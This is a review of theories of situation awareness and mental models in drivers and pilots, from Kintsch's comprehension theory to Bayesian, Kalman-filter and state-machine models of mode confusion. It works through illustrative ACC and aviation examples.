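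### Kintsch's account: activate first, select later

In Endsley's account, a person's goal selects a mental model at the start, whereas in Walter Kintsch's 1988 *construction-integration* theory of reading, selection comes last. In the construction stage, each new piece of text activates whatever knowledge it is linked to, relevant or not. In the integration stage, the activated ideas that fit together strengthen one another, and those that don't fit lose their activation.

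Richter and Singer illustrate the two stages with the sentence "The turtle ate lettuce." Construction produces the ideas that the turtle was feeding, that turtles are herbivores, and that turtles walk slowly. The idea about walking has few links to the others, so it fades during integration, while the others stay active and help the reader understand the next sentence.

Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, contrasts this with older theories in which a schema worked like a filter, letting through the inferences that fit it and blocking the rest. In his theory, the schema is one constraint among many, although a major one. His example is a short story about a woman who goes grocery shopping and gets annoyed. Annoyance isn't part of the usual shopping routine, so a strict filter would remove it. In Kintsch's simulation, the shopping schema becomes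 the most active item and connects most of the story, but the annoyance remains because other sentences support it.

In a 2007 handbook chapter, Durso, Rawson and Girotto argued that operators understand a changing situation much as readers understand a text. Baumann, Rösler and Krems (2007), in *Situation Awareness and Secondary Task Performance While Driving*, applied Kintsch's theory of text comprehension to drivers. In their example, a traffic light turning yellow activates two incompatible interpretations: "I have to slow down and stop" and "I have to speed up to get through." If the driver also knows that the police monitor this intersection, that knowledge adds activation to stopping and inhibits speeding up. The stronger interpretation becomes part of her situation model, and she stops.

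### A worked example: the car ahead brakes

A small calculation shows how this can turn a gap in stored knowledge into a wrong prediction. Two drivers each see that the car ahead is braking hard and that their ACC is active. Each could interpret this as "ACC will handle it" or "I have to brake." Driver B knows that ACC brakes only moderately, but Driver A doesn't.

Each item has an activation, *a*, and each link between two items has a strength, *w*. The strength is 0.5 if the items support each other and −0.5 if they conflict. Hard braking ahead supports both interpretations, because either could follow from it. Active ACC supports only "ACC will handle it." The two interpretations conflict. Driver B's extra knowledge has positive links to both observations and to "I have to brake," and a negative link to "ACC will handle it."

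At the start, the two observations have an activation of 1, and everything else is at 0. On each pass, every item keeps its own activation and adds what it receives through its links:

new *a*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ⱼ

Any negative result becomes 0. Then all the activations are divided by the largest one so they don't grow forever. For example, after the first pass, Driver A's "I have to brake" is at 0.5. On the second pass it gains 0.5 from the braking car and loses 0.5 to "ACC will handle it," so it stays at 0.5. The largest activation on that pass is 1.75, so "I have to brake" ends the pass at 0.5 divided by 1.75, or 0.29.

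| Pass | Driver A: "ACC will handle it" | Driver A: "I have to brake" | Driver B: "ACC will handle it" | Driver B: "I have to brake" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Driver A ends up certain that ACC will handle the situation, although she saw everything Driver B saw. Driver B also leans toward that interpretation at first. Her knowledge of the limit becomes active on the first pass and begins to affect the two interpretations on the second. By the third pass, the interpretation that ACC will not handle the situation is the stronger one. She also takes longer to settle because she has a real conflict to resolve.

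Knowing about the limit isn't always enough. If the four links to Driver B's extra knowledge have a strength of 0.25 instead of 0.5, "ACC will handle it" stays ahead, with 0.94 against 0.23 after seven passes. This could describe a driver who read the warning once, when she bought the car. She would still answer a question about it correctly, but in an emergency it would come to mind too weakly to outweigh the more familiar idea.

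The numbers are invented, and a different choice of links would give a different winner. The real theory has the same weakness, because a researcher who can choose the links after seeing what people did can explain almost any result. She needs to measure the links separately or make predictions that hold for any reasonable choice.

### Evidence from drivers

Baumann and colleagues used the second approach. If drivers need working memory to keep their situation model up to date, a mentally demanding task should impair it even when they can still watch the road. Nineteen people drove on a simulated three-lane highway while listening to a text, asking an automated telephone service about trains, or writing on a handheld computer with a stylus. The simulation stopped without warning, and the drivers had to say how many cars were in a particular place.

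Drivers with no extra task were right 72 percent of the time about the left lane *behind* them, which they could know only from the mirrors and memory. Listening made no difference (74 percent), but accuracy fell to 55 percent with the train service and 58 percent with writing, as the theory predicts. Writing did not hurt answers about the lanes *ahead*, although the theory predicts that it should, because drivers looking at a small screen can't see the traffic. For the right lane ahead, drivers scored 75 percent both with no task and while writing. This was surprising because, in a separate laboratory test, people who were writing responded to only 17 percent of shapes that flashed up off to the side, compared with 84 percent when they had nothing else to do. Baumann and colleagues suggest that short glances and peripheral vision were enough to keep track of the cars in front.

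The result for the lane behind has two possible explanations. Talking to the train service may have made drivers forget the cars they had seen, or it may have made them check their mirrors less. Only forgetting would support the comprehension theory. Baumann and colleagues mention both explanations, but the drivers' answers can't distinguish between them. Endsley would also expect a demanding task to harm the situation model, so the experiment isn't evidence for Kintsch's mechanism over hers.

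*Driving with Foresight* (Mühl, Koob and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to showing an interpretation as it forms. People watched videos in which a car in the next lane approached an obstacle, such as a parked bus. They pressed a button when they first suspected that the car would move into their lane, and again when they were confident it would. On average, the first press came about 7.5 seconds after the first relevant cue, and the second about 8 seconds after that. A harder memory task delayed the first suspicion by about a second but had no effect on the confident judgment. A turn signal made people much more likely to reach a confident judgment, but they did not reach it any faster.

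Mühl and colleagues connect this to the chapter by Durso, Rawson and Girotto, which describes understanding as advancing in cycles, each testing the assumptions the person has formed so far. The long delay between suspicion and confidence fits that description better than it fits a single moment of recognition. The evidence that stored knowledge helps was weaker. Eleven ambulance drivers, who each drove at least 50,000 kilometers a year, suspected the lane change about a second earlier than 26 students who drove very little, but with so few people the difference could have been due to chance.

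Testing assumptions also matters after someone has settled on an interpretation. Richter and Singer describe *validation*, a later addition to Kintsch's theory, in which readers continually check whether new information is accurate and consistent with what they already believe. For example, people take longer to read that Mary ordered a cheeseburger if they have read earlier that she is a vegetarian. But readers often fail to revise their situation model when they should. Some resistance to revision is useful because it protects the model from brief interruptions. The same resistance could lead a driver to dismiss the first sign that ACC isn't slowing the car.

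### Where the two mechanisms differ

The two accounts differ mainly in the order of events. For Endsley, a person's goal determines which mental model she uses, and the model then determines what she looks for and how she interprets it. For Kintsch, cues activate knowledge without top-down control, and a structure such as a schema controls the interpretation only if it has enough links to the other active items. If the driver sees a ball roll across the road while she is thinking about her exit, in Kintsch's account the ball activates "a child may follow" whatever her goal is, while in Endsley's it has to interrupt the goal first, as the chime did.

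The two accounts differ less once a person has settled on an interpretation. Kintsch agrees that an established schema has a powerful influence, and that people at first interpret ambiguous information to fit it. So both accounts predict that a driver who believes ACC is following the motorcycle will take a slightly shrinking gap as normal.

Baumann and colleagues call Endsley's model "rather vague" about how its processes work, which seems fair. She doesn't specify how closely cues have to match a prototype, or what happens when they match two prototypes equally well. Kintsch's theory handles such conflicts, as the yellow light shows, but it doesn't explain how people choose what to look at. A reader gets words in the order the writer chose, while a driver has to decide where to look, and things may change before she looks at them. Endsley's model is strongest here, because in it the driver's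 goals and mental models guide the search. A researcher could add the driver's goal to Kintsch's network, but would then have to decide how strong to make its links.

Neither account fully explains projection. Baumann and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers store expectations with familiar types of situation, so recognizing an approaching traffic light also activates their expectation of what usually happens next. They say this works especially well in routine situations. In an unfamiliar one, the driver has no stored expectation to activate. In Endsley's account, she would run her mental model forward, and Kintsch thinks that deliberate problem solving takes over when normal comprehension breaks down. Both are plausible, but neither explains step by step how a driver gets from "ACC has not detected the motorcycle" to "I will reach it in four seconds."

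### Simulated drivers who take back control

One way to find such gaps is to build a computer program that has to carry out every step. Baumann and Krems (2009), in *A Comprehension Based Cognitive Model of Situation Awareness*, announced a project to build such a program for the comprehension theory in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. An ACT-R program has separate modules for functions such as vision and memory, and if-then rules that act on their contents.

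Scharfe-Scherf, Wiese and Russwinkel (2022), in *A Cognitive Model to Anticipate Variations of Situation Awareness and Attention*, used ACT-R to simulate drivers of a car that normally drives itself but sometimes asks the driver to take over. The simulated driver starts out busy with another task. It directs its gaze by giving each area a value:

guidance value = relevance + salience − effort

Relevance depends on the current task and how often the area changes, salience is how much something stands out, and effort is how far the eyes have to move. In this computational version of Endsley's alarm, the highly salient takeover request draws the gaze and switches the goal, which changes the relevance of every other area.

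The simulated driver then builds its situation model piece by piece, with a slot for each of three lanes. It looks ahead first. If there is a car in front, it looks twice to find out whether the distance is shrinking. If so, it decides to overtake on the left, and otherwise it checks whether the right lane is free. A lane it hasn't looked at yet holds a placeholder meaning "unknown." A human driver might well have a default there, such as "probably empty at this time of night." Supplying such defaults is one of the main things a mental model does in Endsley's account, and the program leaves it out.

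Scharfe-Scherf and colleagues compared 360 takeovers simulated by a program with 360 by 20 people in a driving simulator. Average decision times were close in most of the six traffic situations, but people's times varied far more. In one easy situation, people took between 0.73 and 12.42 seconds to decide, while the program took between 4.58 and 6.48. The program also made 42 wrong decisions, compared with 13 by people, mostly for different reasons. It tended to miss a vehicle, or to speed up or brake too much at the start. People mostly made errors because they were overwhelmed, braking hard and then settling behind a slow vehicle or moving to the right.

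Some of the missing variety probably comes from missing knowledge. Every simulated driver has the same rules and picks one at random when several fit. The model doesn't learn, so it can't represent the difference between a driver's first takeover and her fiftieth, and it has no projection stage. *Modelling Level 1 Situation Awareness in Driving*, Rehman's thesis at the University of Waterloo, uses a related framework and simulates only perception, the first of Endsley's three levels. These programs can therefore show how a driver might miss a car she never looked at, but they can't yet simulate a driver who watches a motorcycle the whole time and expects ACC to brake for it.

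## The two layers in mathematical form

Probability theory is a simple way to describe a driver who watches a motorcycle the whole time and still expects ACC to brake for it. Her general rules about ACC are represented separately from her beliefs about the present moment, so a researcher can change one without changing the other.

### Rules and beliefs

Let *s* be the current state of the machine and its surroundings, *u* what the driver does, and *s′* the next state. The driver can't see the state directly. She sees only an observation *o*, such as a dashboard symbol or a shrinking gap. Her mental model consists of two sets of rules, either of which may be wrong:

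- *T*(*s′* | *s*, *u*) is the probability she gives to the next state being *s′* if the current state is *s* and she does *u*.
- *O*(*o* | *s′*, *u*) is the probability she gives to observing *o* if she has done *u* and the state is now *s′*.

Her situation model is *b*(*s*), the probability she gives to each possible current state. After each new observation, she replaces it with

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*o* | *s′*, *u*) · Σₛ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *u*) *b*(*s*) / *N*.

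The sum Σₛ, taken over every state the machine might have been in, gives her prediction before she looks. She then multiplies the prediction by *O*, which favors the states that would explain what she sees. Dividing by *N*, the total of these products over all the next states, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, applied at every step. If she runs only the prediction part, she gets a projection. If she observes nothing that bears on some item, such as whether the sensor has detected the van, her belief about it comes entirely from *T*, like a default value.

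*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) describes both layers in this form, calling the rules an "internal model" and the probabilities a "belief". The paper is about foraging animals, so equating these with an operator's mental model and situation model is an interpretation. Mamessier and Feigh themselves make a similar match for pilots. Other engineers use the terms differently. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an approach in which "mental model" means the probability a person gives to each current state, which this report calls the situation model.

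### Two drivers and a stopped car

Suppose two drivers are each traveling at 100 km/h with ACC active when a stopped car appears ahead. Driver A's mental model gives a probability of 0.95 that ACC will brake for it, and Driver B's gives 0.20. Both watch the road, and neither feels any braking.

The drivers agree on how likely a lack of braking is in each case. If ACC is going to brake, the probability that it still hasn't started is 0.5 after one second, 0.1 after two and 0.02 after three. If it isn't going to brake, the probability of no braking is always 1. After two seconds, Driver A compares 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for "it will brake" with 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for "it won't". Her belief that it will brake is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.05), or 0.66.

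| Seconds without braking | Distance traveled | A's belief that ACC will brake | B's belief that ACC will brake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 m | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 28 m | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 56 m | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 83 m | 0.28 | 0.005 |

Suppose each driver reconsiders once a second and brakes when she thinks ACC is more likely to fail than to work. Driver B brakes immediately, while Driver A waits three seconds. If the stopped car was 120 meters away at the start, Driver A has 37 meters left when she brakes, but she needs about 48 meters to stop from this speed, even braking hard (8 meters per second squared). She will hit the car although she watched it the whole time and revised her belief correctly. In test-track experiments, some drivers have crashed into objects they were watching, apparently for a similar reason.

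A more cautious driver with the same mental model might avoid the crash. If Driver A brakes whenever her belief falls below 0.9, she does so after two seconds, with 64 meters left. Her action depends on both what she expects and how bad she thinks a mistake would be.

Writing the beliefs as odds shows why the two drivers still disagree after watching the same road. Driver A starts with odds of 19 to 1 that ACC will brake, and Driver B with odds of 1 to 4, so A's odds are 76 times B's. Each second without braking multiplies both drivers' odds by the same number. After three seconds, both are much less confident that ACC will brake, but A's odds are still 76 times B's.

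The other set of rules, *O*, can also be wrong. Suppose another driver starts with the same 0.95 probability as Driver A that ACC will brake, but has often felt it brake late. If ACC is going to brake, she thinks the probability that it hasn't started yet is 0.9 after one second, 0.6 after two and 0.3 after three. After three seconds without braking, her belief that it will brake is still 0.85, because the warning sign that Driver A also sees looks to her like ACC's usual behavior.

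### The right rules and the wrong mode

Driver C has an accurate mental model and knows that ACC slows down for a slower car ahead 99 percent of the time. But she has turned on standard cruise control by mistake and assigns a probability of 0.95 to ACC being active.

When she comes up behind a slower car, the probability she assigns to her car slowing down is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.94, almost the same as Driver A's prediction for the stopped car. If the timing of the braking is also the same, her belief falls to 0.24 after three seconds, so an observer could hardly tell the two drivers apart.

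A look at the dashboard would help only Driver C. Suppose she misreads the cruise-control symbol 1 percent of the time. One glance lowers her belief that ACC is active from 0.95 to 0.16, and her expectation that the car will slow down falls with it. Driver A already knows that ACC is active, so a glance leaves her expectation at 0.95.

A glance helps only if the display looks different in the two modes. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. But the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. The pilots presumably knew about both modes, but they couldn't tell from the number that they were in the wrong one, because it was the number they expected to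 see.

### Inferring a person's rules from her actions

The drivers' probabilities are invented. To estimate real ones, a researcher can assume that people act sensibly given what they believe, and then look for the beliefs that would make their actions sensible. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this for the rule *T*. They assumed that a person in state *s* chooses action *u* with probability

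*P*(*u* | *s*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *u*) / Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *v*),

where the sum runs over every available action *v*. *Q*(*s*, *u*) is how well she expects to do in the long run if she takes that action, as calculated with her own *T*. The exponential makes better actions more likely without making her choose the best one every time. If the researcher knows her goal, a computer can search for the *T* that makes her recorded actions most probable.

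Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People crashed often. The computer found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game with smaller forces. To help them, it worked out where the player would have expected each action to take the lander, based on the slower game, and chose the action that came closest to producing that result in the real one.

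With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that it matched what the players believed, because the comparison was with no help at all and the help also cut the lander's average speed by 30 percent. Slower flight probably makes the game easier whatever the player believes about it.

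Like Rouse and Morris before them, Reddy and colleagues point out that several versions of *T* can explain the same actions equally well. If a person only ever flies to one landing site, a computer can explain everything she does by assuming she thinks every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues reduced this problem by using nine landing sites. They also mention that people may instead play poorly because they know the true rules but can't plan with them fast enough, and so fall back on simpler ones.

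The method also has no *b*. It assumes that the player knows the current state, which is reasonable in a game that shows everything on the screen. A researcher who used it on Driver C would attribute her mistake to her rules, when it came from her belief about the mode.

Wu and colleagues estimate both layers. In their task, an animal can look for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at certain rates, and a colored light on each box gives an unreliable clue about whether food is there. They simulated an animal with wrong assumptions. For example, food appeared in the first box with a probability of 0.15 per time step, but the animal assumed 0.20. They recovered the animal's assumptions and the value it placed on rewards and effort from its observations and actions, and could then estimate its changing belief about each box.

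A simulation is a sensible first test because the researchers know the right answer. But they also knew everything the simulated animal had observed, and they gave it a correct understanding of the task's structure, with only the numbers wrong. A researcher studying drivers would have to find out what each driver had noticed. A driver who has never heard of standard cruise control also has a mental model that lacks a whole mode, which is a bigger mistake than getting a rate wrong.

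### Simulated pilots who estimate between glances

Mamessier and Feigh wanted to simulate how a poor mental model damages a pilot's situation awareness. They represent the pilot's belief about each quantity she tracks, such as altitude or speed, as a bell curve centered on her best estimate, with a width that represents how unsure she is. Her mental model contains rules for how these quantities change, which she uses to update her estimates between glances at the instruments. It also contains rules for how the autopilot changes modes.

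They propose updating the curves with something like a *Kalman filter*, a standard engineering method for combining a prediction with a measurement. In its simplest form,

new estimate = prediction + *K* · (reading − prediction), with *K* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *r*²).

Here *σ* is the pilot's uncertainty about her prediction, and *r* is her uncertainty about the reading. Suppose she last saw an altitude of 3,000 feet and thinks the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute. Half a minute later, she predicts 4,000 feet, but the aircraft is climbing twice as fast as she thinks and the altimeter reads 5,000. With *r* = 50 feet and *σ* = 200 feet, *K* is 0.94, and her new estimate is about 4,940 feet. If she has the same wrong belief about the climb but is overconfident in her prediction, with *σ* = 50 feet, *K* is 0.5 and her new estimate is 4,500 feet, which corrects only half the error.

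A single bell curve can't represent every belief, so Mamessier and Feigh also allow a curve with two peaks. They discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. According to the accident report, the pilot flying hesitated between thinking that the aircraft was going too fast and thinking that it was stalling, meaning that the wings were no longer producing enough lift. Averaging these two beliefs might give a normal speed, which he did not believe the aircraft had. His hesitation between the two beliefs could also explain his inconsistent actions, since a pilot would respond to the two problems in opposite ways.

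The simulated pilot has a limited list of active tasks. If tasks from the radio and the copilot fill it, she checks an instrument late or forgets to check it. Her estimate then depends on her mental model for longer, and a wrong rule in that model has more time to mislead her.

This was mostly a proposal in 2013. Mamessier and Feigh were still testing the program on a simulated arrival at Los Angeles, in which the pilot had basic knowledge of flight dynamics and only monitored the automation. They planned to study the effects of forgotten mode rules later and did not numerically compare pilots with different mental models. In *Pilot mental models and loss of control*, Mamessier, Feigh and colleagues (2014) then ran a pilot's estimates and her knowledge of autopilot modes through events that could lead to loss of control. They call both layers "mental models".

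### Running the machine and the user's model side by side

Modes change in jumps, so a *state machine*, a list of states and the transitions between them, often describes them better than a bell curve. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann wrote one state machine for the device and another for the user's model of it, then searched the combinations for signs of mode confusion. This method uses no probabilities and shows only whether the device and the user's model can disagree.

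In this invented example, an ACC has three states and switches itself from active to standby if a wheel slips. The driver's mental model is correct except that it lacks this transition. The table gives the next state after each event.

| Event | From off | From standby | From active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver presses the on/off button | Standby | Off | Off |
| Driver pushes the lever down | Off | Active | Active |
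| Driver touches the brake | Off | Standby | Standby |
| A wheel slips | Off | Standby | Standby (driver's model: active) |

The search starts with the real state and the driver's state both at "off" and tries every event from every pair it reaches. Pressing the button takes both to standby, and pushing the lever takes both to active. If a wheel then slips, ACC returns to standby while the driver still believes it is active. Only four of the nine possible pairs are reachable, and this last one is the only one where the two states disagree.

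The search also shows how the disagreement ends. From that pair, pressing the button takes both to off, pushing the lever takes both to active, and touching the brake takes both to standby. Anything the driver does with the controls makes her belief about ACC's state correct again, so the mistake lasts only while she does nothing. But ACC is designed to let her leave the controls alone. On a gentle downhill stretch, the car might even keep its speed in standby, and she would have no sign of a problem until the van ahead slowed down.

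Three states are easy to check by hand, but checking a real autopilot takes a computer. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, used a program called Murφ to examine an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain climbing to 5,000 feet had armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which should have stopped the climb there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched to a separate mode for leveling off smoothly and disarmed the capture, which had served its purpose. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This canceled the leveling-off mode, leaving nothing to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

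Rushby gave the pilot a plausible mental model with a single yes-or-no item, whether the aircraft would stop at the selected altitude. The answer stays "yes" from when the pilot arms the capture until the aircraft reaches that altitude, unless the pilot disarms it. Murφ found the captain's sequence of events in 0.24 seconds.

Fixing the design took three changes. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby tried his version of this, Murφ found that selecting "altitude hold" during the climb would disarm the capture without the pilot expecting it. He fixed that, and Murφ found another disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was leveling off, she would think she had canceled the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After the third change, the search found no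 more disagreements. Rushby did not know how closely his description matched the real autopilot, so these results show what the method can do but don't establish what was wrong with that aircraft.

He also modeled a pilot who, like Driver C, knows the rules but forgets the current state. He added an event, named "whoops", that could switch her belief about the capture at any moment, and Murφ found many disagreements. Then he added a light that was on whenever the capture was armed and had her check it before every action. She could still be wrong between actions, but the results of her actions no longer surprised her.

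The two state machines don't always have to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that a user's model is good enough if the machine never does anything the model rules out and never fails to do something the model predicts it will do. For example, a driver who thinks that ACC may or may not brake for a stopped car has an incomplete model, but neither outcome will surprise her. A search for any difference between the two state machines would count her uncertainty as a fault. Bredereke and Lankenau warn, however, that keeping several possibilities in mind takes effort and may itself lead to mistakes.

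They add that a user may notice a disagreement long after it begins, and that even a correct mental model can fail, because she may pick the wrong part of her knowledge for the task, miss an event, or lose track of the current mode. They studied Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that automatically switches into a mode for steering around obstacles. A user who doesn't notice the switch may keep the joystick still and end up heading in the wrong direction after the obstacle. The designers therefore made the wheelchair return to its original heading, as such a user would expect.

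### Attention, forgetting and effort

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) distinguishes formal models, which can prove that something holds in every case the model covers, from computational models, which researchers run to see what happens in particular scenarios. Rushby's search is a formal method, and Mamessier and Feigh's pilot is a computational model. A proof covers far more cases than a set of simulation runs, but it applies only to the simplified person in the model.

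The Bayesian example greatly simplifies its drivers, who notice every second without braking, never forget their earlier observations, and do the arithmetic instantly. A researcher could represent a driver who looks away by skipping the observation step, so that her belief changes only according to *T*. But the updating formula doesn't determine when she looks away or what she looks at next. Rushby says that his approach also leaves out overloaded attention and trouble recalling the right mental model. His forgetful pilot can show that a lapse would be dangerous, but not how often lapses happen.

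The number of possible states multiplies with every item added, and *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* warns that complex environments can overwhelm the Bayesian approach. People surely don't keep a probability for each of a million states. Moses and Shamo deal with this by limiting how many inferences an operator can make at one moment. For instance, a driver may see a 25 mph sign and a speedometer reading of 40, and know that speeding can lead to a ticket, but she still has to put these facts together. Rushby suggests measuring the load on an operator by the size of the simplest mental model that can keep up with the machine. If even that model needs many states, the design is probably too complicated.

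Programs built in the ACT-R framework can include memory and learning from the start. *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, by Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, describes one that commands a simulated battle. It has separate parts for recognizing what is there, assessing it, predicting what will happen and choosing an action. The researchers could vary the program's experience and the scenario's complexity, and they questioned it about the current situation the way researchers question people. They had not yet compared its answers with people's because realistic human data were hard to get.

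## Other accounts of how operators understand a situation

A modeler who uses separate terms for a driver's rules and her beliefs assumes that the two are distinct. Some researchers replace both with a single range of expectations. Others look for understanding outside the driver's head, and a few doubt that either term explains anything.

### One hierarchy of predictions

In *Great expectations*, Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017) applied *predictive processing*, a theory from neuroscience, to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts on the *prediction error*, the difference between predicted and actual input. The predictions come from a *generative model*, a learned model of how events in the world produce what a person sees, hears and feels. The model has levels that cover different stretches of time. Low-level predictions concern the next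 moment, such as how the steering wheel will feel. Higher-level predictions, such as "I will change lanes and then exit" and "I will arrive on time", provide context for the levels below.

A person can remove a prediction error by changing either the prediction or the world. If a driver predicts a constant gap and the car ahead starts to look bigger, she can accept that she is closing in on it, or she can brake until the gap is constant again.

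Engström and colleagues give an example based on a real near-crash. A driver comes up behind a truck that is about to leave the road. The truck looks bigger and bigger, which would normally make her brake, but she has seen many trucks leave in time and expects this one to do the same. What she sees matches her prediction, so she has no prediction error to respond to. Then a vehicle she hasn't noticed blocks the truck, which stops in the middle of the road. When the truck is still there after she expected it to be gone, the error grows and she brakes or swerves. An investigator who measured her reaction time from when the truck began to look bigger would conclude that she reacted slowly, perhaps because she was distracted. Engström and colleagues interpret her reaction as a response to the first thing that surprised her.

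Surprise here is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the person gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, an event given a 50 percent chance carries 1 bit of surprise, and one given a 1 percent chance carries 6.6 bits. As *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes, real traffic conflicts often have no clear starting point for measuring a reaction time, and measuring surprise helps with this problem. The simulated driver in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) adds up surprise over time, which fits the finding that people respond faster when a conflict escalates faster.

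A driver who often uses ACC learns to predict how the car ahead will look and how the deceleration will feel when ACC slows down. In this theory, her knowledge of ACC and her expectation for the next two seconds belong to the same hierarchy, with no sharp border between them. A single hierarchy suits some beliefs better than separate layers for the mental model and the situation model. For example, if she notices on a rainy drive that ACC is braking later than usual, that belief covers more than the present moment, but she may drop it when the rain stops.

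A two-layer theorist can reply that the distinction between the layers is still there under other names. Engström and colleagues distinguish *inference*, which updates predictions from moment to moment (*b* in the Bayesian notation), from *model tuning*, which gradually changes the generative model itself (*T* and *O*). They also describe the generative model as a specific form of mental model and say their account aligns closely with Endsley's. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, likewise connects the distinction between long-term and working memory to how fast things change.

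The two accounts differ more on how a driver learns what ACC can't do. Engström and colleagues attribute failures to drivers having little exposure to situations where the system approaches its limits, and they recommend displays that continuously show what the system is doing. On the two-layer account, one sentence in a manual could change what a driver expects the first time she encounters a motorcycle. Experimenters can test this by comparing drivers who have only read about a limit with drivers who have experienced it.

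One of Engström and colleagues' own examples suggests that telling people about a change can quickly affect how they act. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, crashes fell and took two years to return to their earlier level. Engström and colleagues think drivers trusted their predictions less and so looked around more. But on the first day, few Swedes had practised driving on the right in Sweden, so much of their caution presumably came from knowing the rule had changed.

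Predictive processing's account of trust is also hard to test. Engström and colleagues treat trust as the *precision*, or certainty, of a driver's predictions about the system. A driver who is very certain that ACC will brake checks on it less often but gives more weight to any mismatch she notices. She could therefore react late because she wasn't looking, or quickly because the mismatch was striking. To test the account, a researcher would have to specify the size of both effects in advance.

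### Understanding as a loop

In 1976, the psychologist Ulric Neisser described perception as a cycle. A person's schemata direct what she looks at and does, and the results change her schemata, which then direct what she does next. Smith and Hancock (1995), in *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*, used this *perceptual cycle* to argue against having to define situation awareness as either knowledge or a process. They defined awareness as the part of the cycle that stays constant while the person and the environment keep changing each other, so it exists in neither the person nor the environment alone.

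A strong argument for this view is that people act on the situations they are trying to understand. Stanton, Salmon and Walker write in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* that good awareness should help a person create a better situation to be aware of. A driver who isn't sure whether ACC has detected the motorcycle can choose a longer gap or take over the braking. A list of what she knows at one instant would include her uncertainty but not her ability to deal with it.

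Adams, Tenney and Pew also drew on the perceptual cycle in 1995. An earlier paper by Adams and Pew, *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, argues that the process of understanding and its product depend on each other, because what a pilot already understands determines what she notices and how she interprets it. The paper describes a 1987 crash at Detroit. Air traffic control interrupted the crew's checklist before they had checked the flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. A runway change and confusion about the taxiway then distracted them, and they took off without lowering the flaps. The crew had also received an alert about wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. When the aircraft got into trouble, they interpreted the symptoms as wind shear and responded accordingly.

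Adams and Pew also divide memory more finely than the two-layer account does. A few items are in the pilot's *explicit focus*, and the rest of the current situation is in her *implicit focus*, which takes her longer to retrieve. Of two inactive stores, one holds a record of the flight so far and the other holds her general knowledge. The record of the flight is hard to place in the two-layer account, since it concerns one particular situation but isn't part of her active picture. A two-layer theorist could answer that the layers differ in what they represent, not in how quickly a person can recall it. That works, but then the situation model can't simply be whatever is active in memory.

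Endsley replied to such critics in 2015 that her model also contains a feedback loop, in which people gather information and act on the environment. Neisser's perceptual cycle needs something like a mental model too, because its schemata are stored knowledge. The pilots who could still answer questions minutes after their simulator froze had nothing to act on, so at least part of their understanding persisted after the loop stopped.

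An experimenter could test the two views by giving two drivers the same training and the same view of the road, but letting only one of them control the car. The passive driver should be worse at predicting what happens next if understanding depends on the loop, but just as good if it depends only on what people know and perceive. The experimenter would need to track both drivers' eyes, because people in control may look more carefully. Engström and colleagues also expect passive monitoring to differ from active driving, but call this an open question.

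### Awareness spread across people and equipment

Stanton, Salmon and others go further with *distributed situation awareness*, which treats awareness as an *emergent* property of a whole system of people and equipment, one that comes from the interactions between the parts. Each person or device has some of the information, and they exchange it in what Stanton and colleagues call *transactions*. People's interpretations of the information need to be compatible, but they don't have to match. For example, two pilots can hear the same instruction from air traffic control and use it differently because one is flying and the other is monitoring.

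This account describes well what goes wrong behind the motorcycle. The driver sees the motorcycle but doesn't know that the sensor has not detected it, and the system has no way to alert her. Stanton and colleagues describe Air France Flight 447 in similar terms. The aircraft's systems lost the correct airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why.

A truck hit a passenger train at a railroad crossing near Kerang, Australia, killing 11 people. Investigators could not determine why the driver had failed to respond properly to the warning lights, and a jury later acquitted him. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) instead takes the wider view and lists failures throughout the rail system. Nobody had passed on reports of near misses, a risk assessment had not raised enough concern to get barriers installed soon, and features of the site hid the approaching train.

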